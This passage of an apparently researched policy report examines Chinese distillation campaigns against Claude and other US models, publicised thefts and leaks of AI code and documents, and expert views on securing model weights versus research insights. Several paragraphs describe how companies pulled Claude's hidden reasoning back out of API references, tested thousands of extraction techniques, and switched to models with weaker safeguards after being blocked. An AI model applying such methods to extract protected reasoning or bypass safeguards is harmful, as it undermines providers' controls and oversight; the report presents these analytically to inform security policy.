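| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Lambert's judgement about V4 may still be right, since DeepSeek released a preview of that model in April, before these exchanges, but it does not apply to whatever DeepSeek trained next.

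Alibaba mainly wanted reasoning traces for software engineering, long tasks and work as an agent. Its system added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, though it does not say how much those models improved.

On Lambert's assumption, Alibaba would have collected 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, far more text than fine-tuning normally needs. Perhaps the exchanges were shorter, or Alibaba discarded most of them. Agents also inflate such totals, because each step of a task is usually a separate request that repeats the conversation so far. The February estimate may be inflated for the same reason, since MiniMax was also collecting agents' work.

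Many exchanges also produced no new training examples. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Z.ai, and most of them cleaned up outputs Z.ai had already collected. Z.ai also had Claude grade answers, filter data and write tasks with solutions. This work may have been valuable, but it shows that the number of requests is a poor measure of the size of the resulting dataset.

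According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their paying customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' output. This gave the companies good prompts as well as answers, without the expense of writing the prompts. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi also sent its users' coding sessions to Claude, but did not show the users Claude's replies. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of one of its models partly to gather more of these sessions.

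Moonshot and DeepSeek also recovered Claude's hidden reasoning traces. Claude's API returned a coded reference to the hidden reasoning so that a later request in the same conversation could use it. The two companies saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. The gains from these campaigns may therefore have been closer to those measured in experiments with full traces than to those measured with answers alone. Anthropic has since changed its API to make such methods harder.

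Some of the gain came from using Claude as an engineering and research assistant rather than from distilling its outputs. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and reinforcement-learning environments, and to research model architectures. SenseTime, another of the seven companies, used it to write distillation software and monitor training runs. Any customer with a good coding agent gets this kind of help, and a company cut off from Claude would lose it along with the training data.

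The totals also omit some collection. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had gathered them from people using Claude through other companies' services. MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company, apparently to save its customers' exchanges with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Requests like these come from people with ordinary reasons for using Claude, so a provider looking for unusual prompts could easily miss them. The totals could also be too high, because companies share resellers. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

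Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation gave "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It also found that a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. This is the most relevant evidence any provider has mentioned. But Anthropic gives no scores and does not name the student models, so "significant" could mean a few points on a benchmark or several months of progress.

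### What Chinese researchers have published

Chinese researchers also describe the practice in their own papers, and they had no interest in making it look like theft. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, covers dozens of papers from 2024 to 2026 and focuses on work by military and security researchers. The first three examples in the table come from Reuters and the others from Cheung.

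| Researchers | US model | What they collected | Student | Effect described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University, 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | About 5,000 answers, which became 10,750 examples in two languages | Qwen2.5-72B | Not stated |
| Alibaba, 2025 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Training material in languages other than Chinese | Smaller Qwen models | Not stated |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, 2026 | GPT-4o | Plans for coordinating agents on programming problems | A smaller model | Not stated |
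| Xidian University and a police laboratory, 2024 | InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model | Eight answers per question, with the weaker ones corrected by hand | Not stated | "Greatly improved" performance |
| A military unit, possibly of the Rocket Force, 2025 | GPT-3.5 | Summaries of computer code | Several small models | Summaries about as good as the teacher's |

These projects were small and mostly aimed at one skill. The code summaries are the clearest success, and they fit the 2023 results on narrow imitation. None of the examples shows a company using outputs from US models to catch up in overall capability. Reuters concluded that distillation can preserve selected skills in a cheaper model, but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

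A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that collecting outputs appeals to companies short of computing power because they can pay for the answer to a hard question once and then reuse it in training. Lambert similarly argues that a company with more money than chips can use someone else's computing power by buying outputs. The Shanghai researchers warned, however, that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

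Cheung's evidence that China's leading models were also distilled from US ones is weaker. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences used unusual prompts to get models to reveal their origins. Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. But people often post conversations with Claude and ChatGPT online, so a model can learn such phrases from ordinary scraped text. Even if both companies trained on US models' outputs, these answers don't show how much their models learned from them.

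Some of the other cases are hard to check. Three of Cheung's references seem to have been swapped. For instance, he cites a paper on watermarks as the source for an experiment with hidden instructions in images. He presents another paper as an attempt to conceal where a model came from, but judging by its title, it is about planting a hidden flaw in a jointly trained model. He notes that Chinese journals often publish work one to two years after it was done, so most of the experiments used US models from 2023 and 2024. Cheung judges that distilling Western models is important but not decisive for Chinese AI.

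### What the US government added

A White House memorandum on distillation, published in April 2026, stated that the government had information about "industrial-scale campaigns", mainly from China. The public evidence for their effect was thin. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who signed the memorandum, said the resulting models did not match the full capabilities of the originals, although companies could sell them more cheaply.

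In September, three US security agencies named six companies, five of them on Anthropic's lists and the sixth StepFun. MeriTalk reported that, according to the agencies, the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since late 2024, from GPT, Gemini and Grok models as well as Claude. This extends the evidence beyond one provider, but it is not independent confirmation if the agencies relied on the providers' own logs. "Billions of tokens" is also too imprecise to test Lambert's estimate. CyberScoop reported that the agencies inferred from the scale of the campaigns that distillation was a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. The scale is good evidence of effort, but the companies could have made the same effort for a modest gain.

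### The dispute over the effect

A US official told Reuters that the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing distillation as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

CNAS makes the fullest public case that these campaigns have a large effect. It argues that capable companies in a highly competitive market would not invest in them unless they were worthwhile. It also points out that China has fewer data companies like Scale AI, which may leave developers there more dependent on outputs from US models. And it quotes a researcher at Fudan University who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

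A company's investment in collecting outputs shows only that it expects at least a modest benefit, because outputs are cheap. At GPT-5.4 mini's price of $4.50 per million output tokens, the 130 to 325 billion tokens attributed to MiniMax would cost $0.6 million to $1.5 million. Even at ten times that price, they would cost at most about a tenth of the $141 million MiniMax spent on R&D computing in a year. A company could reasonably pay that for a small improvement in a product it was about to launch.

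Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, takes a position in between. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators that distillation clearly gives Chinese developers some help. She said that public information does not show how much, but that distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the primary reason they can follow US companies so quickly. A developer can use outputs to speed up or skip some phases of training, she said, but still has to carry out the others. Lambert similarly doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in Chinese companies' post-training, partly because reinforcement learning requires a model to make its own attempts.

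Sceptics often cite DeepSeek. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) observes that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet its models were among China's best, which counts against a simple link between the number of requests and capability. But the paper was written in July, before Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek had run a much larger campaign that month. Anthropic's count also excludes any outputs DeepSeek may have collected from OpenAI.

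Chinese academics and officials also reject the American account. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that DeepSeek's more efficient attention mechanisms and other architectural advances could not have come from reading a model's answers. This is a fair point about efficiency, but it leaves open how much of the models' skill in coding or tool use came from US outputs. The Chinese embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In talks with US officials in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official familiar with the talks. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make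 AI cheaper for industry, but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

Almost everyone with access to the relevant records has a stake in the answer. Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the campaigns to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. The Chinese companies want investors and customers to see their models as their own work. The official who called distillation the main reason and the two people who disagreed were all anonymous, and their claims were published without figures.

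Evidence from companies that lost access would be more informative. The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is one possible case, but nobody has said how much of it came from blocked distillation. Another difficulty is that a blocked company can switch to other models. When Claude Fable's safeguards got in the way of Z.ai's earlier attempt to collect cybersecurity data, Z.ai's researchers turned to an older Claude model and to another US company's best model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Blocking one teacher therefore sets a rival back only by the difference between that teacher and the next best one it can reach.

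### The comparison that would show the effect

CNAS describes an experiment that would directly measure the gain from distillation by training the same Chinese base model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without it. Outsiders would have difficulty running it because they don't have the developer's base model or private data, and the collected outputs are scattered among several US providers. CNAS estimates that a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

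Comparing developers' benchmark scores does not isolate the effect of distillation. Chinese models come closer to US ones in coding and science than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern if coding and science skills were easier to copy, but CNAS points out that it would also appear if Chinese companies had put their limited resources into the skills that customers pay for.

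The experiment would also need a third run, because a company that lost access to Claude would replace Claude's outputs in its training data with outputs from its own models or from the best open-weight model.

| Training run | Extra data | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | The starting point |
| B | Outputs from the best available open-weight model | What the company could do without US outputs |
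| C | Outputs collected from closed US models | What the company did |

The difference between runs C and A is the total effect of the collected outputs, and the difference between C and B is what the company gained by taking them from a closed model. That gain could be small even if the total effect is large, as Zhang and colleagues' comparison of R1 with GPT-5.4 mini suggests. To measure the gain in computing power, the researchers could give run B more of it until B matched C. They would also have to remove the US models' other contributions from A and B, such as grades, cleaned data and written tasks.

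A provider could run a smaller version of this test now, because it has logs of the exchanges and can download open-weight models from several of the companies it accuses. Without those companies' private data the result would be approximate, but it would be based on the outputs they collected. Providers also know when they banned each group of accounts, so they could check whether the affected company's progress then slowed more in the skills it had been copying than in others. Short interruptions may not show up, though. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second pool. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI investigate and also test whether open-weight models can already provide the same improvement.

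## Known thefts and leaks of code, documents and data

The companies behind the distillation campaigns collected model outputs, which US developers sell. In other cases, an employee or a hacker took material that a developer meant to keep private, or the developer published it by mistake. Court records and press reports show fairly well what left each company, but they contain much less about how anyone used it.

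### Google's supercomputer documents

The best-documented thief is Linwei Ding, whom Google hired in 2019 as a software engineer to help develop its supercomputing data centres. From spring 2022 to spring 2023, he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totalling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors treated 105 of them as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

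The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the stolen secrets as the design of Google's custom AI chips and of its GPU systems, the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. The list includes no weights, training data or training recipes.

Such documents could help a rival set up a large cluster sooner and run it better. For example, if better coordination software raised a cluster's utilisation from 25% to 35%, a 90-day training run would take 64 days and cost 29% less. The chip designs would be harder to use, because the rival would also need engineers to turn them into a product and a factory able to make it. Ding copied documents, so a rival would still have had to write much of the software. AI agents in the speedrunning experiments lost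 most of a technique's benefit when they worked from a description.

Two Chinese companies stood to gain from the files. One, Rongshu, offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding founded the other, Zhisuan, while he still worked for Google. He told investors that Zhisuan could replicate Google's AI supercomputing technology and that he was one of ten people in the world who could do so. Prosecutors argued that the files let him "skip huge parts of the design process". His lawyer replied that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them.

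The judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of espionage in August 2026 because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He upheld the theft convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers later cited the judge's finding that Ding had made no product from the files and seemed unable to get his company going. This finding of no gain is the closest any of these cases comes to a judgement about capability. But it applies to a founder with a struggling startup, and a laboratory that already had thousands of chips and a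 team to run them might have put the same files to use within weeks.

In October 2026, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the startup programme that had given it seed capital, and three related companies. It accused Zhisuan of having "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). That wording would also cover a company that took part in a theft but gained nothing from it. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. The Justice Department is appealing against the espionage acquittal, and Ding is appealing against his conviction.

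Prosecutors said that Ding had undercut a decade of work and millions of dollars of investment, while his lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss. Chhabria sentenced him to a year in prison, less a day, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). None of these figures measures what a rival could gain. Google's investment shows what the technology cost to develop the first time, and its losses could be close to zero even if the files saved someone else a year, because Google still had its own copies.

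### OpenAI's internal discussions

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The account comes from two people who spoke anonymously to The New York Times, whose story The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). OpenAI's executives thought the hacker was acting alone and knew of no link to any foreign state, and they did not inform law enforcement. There is no public sign that the details reached a rival.

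The forum discussions could have been valuable because of their timing. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Chinese developers took 14 months to pass it. A Chinese laboratory that received the complete recipe for GPT-4 around the time of its release, and needed three months for its own training run, could have saved up to 11 months. A discussion forum is unlikely to contain a complete recipe, but it may well show which ideas worked, which ones the researchers had abandoned, and what they planned to try next. A well-equipped laboratory could have used such hints to narrow its search, but an individual hacker could have done little with them except sell them.

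After an intruder stole messages from OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical programme manager there, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disagreed with much of what he later said about its work. The dispute was about what a more capable intruder might take, and the theft of the messages provided little evidence on that question.

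### Claude Code and the value of a harness

On 31 March 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found that Anthropic had published the readable source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Version 2.1.88 included a source map, a debugging file that maps the compressed code customers run back to the code programmers wrote. The leak exposed over 512,000 lines in about 1,900 files, and people made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub before Anthropic had the code taken down, according to *Inside Claude Code*. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the leak a packaging mistake caused by human error, not a security breach.

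The files contained the harness, which is the software that lets a model act as an agent, but not the model's weights. A language model only produces text, so other software has to open the files, run the commands and show the model what happened. A harness does this in a loop:

1. It sends the model the task, some standing instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model replies with a request, such as to run a project's tests.
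3. The harness checks whether the user allows this, runs the command and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The model reads the result and makes its next request, until it considers the task finished.

On long tasks, the harness also has to decide what to keep, because the conversation eventually outgrows what the model can read at once.

A good harness, the software that surrounds a model, can make a large difference without any change to the weights. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish about 36% of such tasks. If the harness checks each step and this lets the model fix three-quarters of its mistakes, the success rate per step rises to 99.5% and the model finishes about 78% of the tasks. Real tasks are messier, but the arithmetic explains why companies put so much work into harnesses.

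*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that competitors could study how the tool's harness works and use that knowledge to improve their own products. *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (Axios, 2026) adds that the code exposed unreleased features and internal data on model performance. Rivals could start copying those features before launch, and the performance data may have shown them which problems Anthropic was still trying to solve.

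Much of the rest was available by other means. Every customer already had the compressed program, so a patient engineer could have worked out much of it and watched the requests it sent. OpenAI and Google had published the source code of their own command-line coding agents. Anthropic had also accidentally exposed the code of an early version in February 2025, which gave rivals an earlier chance to learn from it. A year later, Claude was still far enough ahead as an agent that distilling from it was unusually valuable. This is weak evidence that its lead did not depend mainly on keeping the harness secret, though Anthropic had improved both the model and the harness in the meantime.

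Programmers reacted within hours to the leak of Anthropic's AI coding tool. One used AI tools to rewrite the code in other programming languages, which kept a version available despite Anthropic's takedown requests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8000 times*. The programmer described the Python version as an overnight project that reproduced the core features without copying the original text. Coding agents therefore make a leaked design easier to reuse and harder for its owner to suppress.

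It is less clear what competing companies did with the leaked code. The Decoder argues that the leak gave them a blueprint for replicating Claude Code's capabilities, but it does not report a product that improved as a result. A large company has legal reasons not to admit to using the code, and it could have taken an idea without leaving a trace in its own software. A harness written for Claude may also work less well with another model, since developers often train a model to use particular tools.

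A researcher could measure the gain fairly easily by running one open-weight model on the same coding tasks with an older public harness and with one based on the leaked design, then comparing the scores. The older harness would have to include everything engineers could have learned from the compressed program, so that the difference showed only what the leak added. No such comparison appears to be public.

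### What a data supplier can expose

In spring 2026, Mercor, which pays specialists to write and grade training material for several leading laboratories, confirmed that it had been breached. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting software to language models, after someone planted malicious code in it. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to early press reports. It was unclear from those reports which customers' project files the attackers had copied, or whether a rival laboratory had obtained any.

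A supplier like this is an attractive target because its customers have to tell it what training examples they want. Each order specifies the skill, the number of tasks, the kind of expert, and the rules for grading answers. Together, a laboratory's orders make up much of its data strategy, and the supplier may receive them months before the resulting model comes out.

A thief who breaks into a supplier shared by several laboratories can compare their training strategies, whereas breaking into one laboratory reveals only one. If three laboratories have each ordered thousands of tasks in which an agent reconciles company accounts, a rival can reasonably conclude that the skill is worth training. If only one has, and keeps ordering more, it may have found something the others have missed. The laboratories' own security does not protect these files, because the supplier keeps them on its own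 systems and relies on software from many other sources.

Stolen orders show what a laboratory bought, but not how it mixed the data, which tasks it threw away or whether the model improved, so a thief could copy an expensive mistake. The finished examples are more directly useful, but a rival with money can commission similar ones, perhaps from the same supplier, whose specialists already know some of the instructions. The breach would therefore have been most useful to a rival that could not hire such specialists, or that wanted to know what the leading laboratories were working toward.

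### Files and people

Laboratories also lose know-how when researchers take jobs with competitors, and most of this is legal. California, where many of the leading laboratories are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a rival. Employees may use their general skills and experience in the new job. Trade secrets remain protected even if an employee has only memorised them, but a former employer will find it much harder to prove where an idea came from than to find a copied file in its logs.

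| What a rival wants | What a person can remember | What stolen files add |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic insights | Most short ones | Exact details and test results |
| Hyperparameters | The most important values | The full settings for each stage |
| Failed experiments | The memorable ones, and why they failed | A fuller record, often without the reasons |
| Training code | The overall design | A working program |
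| Datasets and reinforcement-learning environments | How the team made them | The examples, tasks and graders |
| Judgement about what to try next | Nearly all of it | Very little |

Files are most valuable when exact detail matters or there is too much to remember. People can adapt a technique to a different cluster, notice when it is failing and answer questions that the documents never covered. Ding, for example, had thousands of pages about Google's infrastructure but apparently could not turn them into a working company. Meta replicated GPT-3 with a core team of 11 people and OpenAI's published paper, without needing OpenAI's code.

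A rough calculation suggests that hiring an employee from a frontier company could be worth roughly $11 million to $37 million to a rival planning a $100 million training run. Shlegeris guessed that working inside a frontier company would be as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. If a new employee brought a rival that much of a lead, and each month of secrets is worth 5% to 20% more effective compute, the compute multiplier would be about 1.1 to 1.6. However, Shlegeris was thinking of safety research, and one employee usually knows only part of what a laboratory does, so a single hire may bring far less. Several hires from different teams could bring more.

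In August 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about Grok before leaving for a job at OpenAI. In September it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired several xAI employees to obtain source code and knowledge of how xAI builds and runs its data centres. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to file an amended one. She found that xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI encouraged the employees to take anything, or that they used stolen secrets after joining OpenAI.

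The ruling shows that even if xAI could prove that every file left the company, it would still need evidence that the files affected OpenAI's models. An improvement at OpenAI after the hires would not be enough, because the new employees' lawful experience or the continued work of OpenAI's existing researchers could also explain it. Separating these effects would require comparing employees who brought files with equally skilled ones who did not.

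Restricting who may work at a laboratory would leave it with fewer talented people to hire. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told The New York Times that the company needs "the best and brightest minds" and accepts that this brings some risk. US and California law also forbid the company to reject applicants because of their nationality. A developer can reduce its losses from theft and leaks by telling each employee less, but its researchers then learn less from one another.

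### How the cases came to light

None of these public cases includes a measurement of the recipient's capability before and after the theft. They are also a selected sample, since the public learns only of thefts that someone detects and discloses. Ding copied files for about a year without Google stopping him. Google locked him out in late 2023, about 18 months after he started, when it learned he had presented his startup to investors in China. OpenAI's executives told employees about the 2023 intrusion but not the public, who found out more than a year later. Shou announced the Claude Code leak on social media.

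A thief who avoids publicity and works for a discreet employer is less likely to appear in a list of public cases. Suppose that half of all thieves are skilled, and that the public eventually hears of one in ten skilled thieves and eight in ten careless ones. Only one public case in nine would then involve a skilled thief. These rates are invented, but the example shows why Ding's failure is a poor guide to what a foreign intelligence service could achieve with the same documents.

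Known cases can also make the danger look greater than it is. Prosecutors and companies focus on cases that look serious, and they have reason to describe the stolen material as valuable. A careless employee who copies some files and never opens them again may not appear in any public record.

Recipients of stolen material could supply the missing evidence, but a company that benefited would rather credit its own research. A trade-secret lawsuit can sometimes bring out this evidence, because a court can order the defendant to hand over code, messages and training records. Dated records might show when the defendant began using a technique, which experiments it then cancelled, and how its models' scores changed. That would come close to a before-and-after measurement of the benefit, but the parties often settle first or persuade the judge to seal the technical details.

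## Expert judgements on what to protect first

Developers have to decide what to guard before anyone can measure how much a theft would help a rival. They rely partly on the judgement of security specialists and forecasters, who disagree about whether to protect weights or algorithmic insights first. Some of the disagreement arises because they have different thieves in mind.

### RAND's levels of protection for insights

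Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts for their study of insights. Ten met in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The experts judged which attacks each class of adversary could carry out and which defences would stop them. The researchers then compared the two sets of ratings to find defences that were too weak or needlessly strong.

Of the 44 attack methods in their catalogue, 38 come from RAND's 2024 study of model weights. Most of the six new ones exploit the fact that people can see, remember and repeat an insight. A thief might get a researcher to reveal one at a conference, or read it over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about human sources like these. They also thought that an amateur with $1,000 could succeed with some methods, such as using exposed passwords or tricking staff, because these depend more on the victim's mistakes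 than on the attacker's skill.

How hard an insight is to protect depends on its size, how many people need it, what forms it takes (code, slides, memory) and whether outsiders can detect it. Outsiders could easily notice the idea of a reasoning model, for example, while a training trick may leave no visible sign. An insight's value to a thief also depends on how well it transfers to other models and how long it stays useful. The researchers found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Workshop participants said that even an idea as important as the Transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call.

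RAND sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger adversary than the last. The table gives examples of the measures each level adds to protect insights, on top of those that protect weights.

| Level | Adversary | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection, monitoring of key devices |
| 2 | One skilled professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
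| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, screening of new staff, no personal devices for research |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Encryption between compartments, networks cut off from the internet, strict travel rules |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | No one in more than one top compartment, no remote work, living quarters on site |

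The main principle is compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets among groups so that few people know more than one. Suppose a developer has ten important secrets and 1,000 employees, and each employee has a 0.5% chance of leaking whatever they know. The chance that at least one of n people leaks is

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance for each person. If everyone knows everything, all ten secrets have a 99% chance of getting out. If the developer forms ten groups of 100 and tells each group one secret, any given secret has a 39% chance of leaking, so on average about four get out.

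Separating the groups stops them from learning from one another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little disruption at the first two levels and noticeable constraints at the third, which they compare to existing practice in defence contracting. The top two levels would change how a laboratory works, and a company might need government help to reach them. At level 5, separation is especially awkward for AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

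The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels and on the danger from insiders. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals. Most of those with an intelligence background considered these essential, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth the cost. The experts also disagreed about whether the strictest measures are worth the lost productivity, though neither side disputed that they would be expensive.

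RAND declines to put a value on any particular theft, so none of this shows which insights are worth the expense. It also does not rank the measures within each level. Only one of the 20 participants was a specialist in AI research, so the exercise is better evidence about how secrets leak than about what they are worth. The summary nevertheless warns that theft could "compress years of AI progress". That estimate seems too high for a rival that has ample computing power and is only months behind, though it could be right for a weaker one.

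### A forecast based on one kilobyte

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027, proposes a numerical test of how well a developer protects its secrets. The test covers the most useful 10 kilobytes of information, as plain text or code, that the developer produced in the past month. A developer meets a given level of secrets security if it has a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding adversary from getting more than 1 kilobyte of this information.

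A kilobyte is about 170 words, which takes little more than a minute to say aloud. Dean compares it with weights that fill 2 terabytes and states that stealing secrets needs around a million times less bandwidth. The correct ratio is about two billion:

2 × 10¹² bytes / 10³ bytes = 2 × 10⁹

The error makes his argument look weaker than it is. Moving 2 terabytes in a month takes a steady 6 megabits a second, which a developer can look for and block at the edge of a data centre, but no limit on network traffic will stop someone from repeating a one-kilobyte paragraph. Even if a thief first compressed the weights fourteenfold, as researchers have done with a small model, the file would still be about 140 million times the size of that paragraph.

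Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at the leading US company had broad access to its secrets when he wrote, and that the number would reach 2,000 in 2026. He guessed that 0.5% of them, or five people, were leaking to China, which is roughly the rate of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. He expected the share to peak at 1%, or about 20 people, in 2026. No public evidence confirms these guesses. He forecast that weights would become secure against the strongest states in late 2027, and secrets only in 2028, after the company had cut the number of people with access to about 100.

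The one-kilobyte standard measures how easily information leaks, but it is a poor measure of the damage a leak would do. Progress is uneven, so a kilobyte from an ordinary month might save a rival a few days, while a kilobyte describing the Transformer before its publication could have been worth more than everything else the developer knew.

### The case for weights first

Sella Nevo, a co-author of both RAND studies, argued for protecting weights first in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). Weights combine the results of the developer's computing, data and algorithms, so a thief can skip hundreds of millions of dollars of work and use the model almost at once. The thief also escapes the provider's monitoring and can remove the model's safety training by fine-tuning it.

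In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that stealing a model's weights would be profitable. A thief who sold access to the model would have to compete with the original developer, which can serve it more cheaply. He suggests that another state might pay over $100 million for the weights, but they are worth less if free models are only a few months behind. He also expects a thief to learn little from them about building the next model.

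Nevo replies that he is mainly concerned about misuse. A model that can help someone do something terrible remains dangerous after the developer releases a better one. This argument is strong until a free model has the same dangerous ability, at which point the stolen copy adds little. The argument is therefore stronger for skills such as hacking, where open-weight models lag further behind than they do overall.

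Weights are also one file or a few files, which a developer can keep on a few servers. That helps only if few people can read them. Nevo imagines a company that is 98% confident that each of 50 employees won't steal the weights. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. He doubts that any chief executive knows 50 employees well enough to be even 98% confident in each.

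Still, this problem is easier to solve for weights than for insights. Researchers can experiment on a model through internal tools without being able to copy it, but they cannot work on a technique without knowing what it is. In 2024, Anthropic planned to introduce tools of this kind and to require a colleague's approval for any direct access to weights.

The case for protecting weights first is stronger if models can do AI research. Banerjee thinks an unreleased model would be well worth stealing if it greatly accelerated the thief's own research. By October 2026, Anthropic considered it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. To benefit, a thief would need a lot of computing power to run many copies of the model and the experiments the copies propose.

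### The case for insights first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who warned its board about theft, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that insights need strong protection years before weights do. He accepted that weights would become decisive once models could automate research, but thought stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe would do little for China. He wrote that the techniques behind much more capable models were already under development, so a leak could help a rival build those models later.

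He estimated that stolen secrets could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. His estimate assumed that algorithms would improve about 3.2-fold a year and that American laboratories would be years ahead if they kept their secrets. At that rate, a two-year lead gives a tenfold advantage, and a four-year lead gives a hundredfold advantage. A rival three to eight months behind would gain a factor of only about 1.3 to 2.2 from the theft.

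Aschenbrenner could reply that the gap is small because the secrets have been leaking. He predicted that laboratories would move further apart once they stopped publishing. But distillation or independent discovery could also explain why rivals have stayed close. He also expected occasional breakthroughs that no amount of computing could replace, and an average rate of progress does not capture their value.

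Insights are easy to carry. Aschenbrenner claimed that a spy could pick them up at San Francisco parties or by looking through office windows, and RAND's third security level includes measures to prevent people from seeing in. But if secrets are this hard to keep, a developer may get less protection for its money by guarding them than by guarding weights. Aschenbrenner answers that quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He thinks that only dozens of people need the implementation details of a given breakthrough, even if many more know the basic idea. If each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 14% with 30 people and 99% with 1,000.

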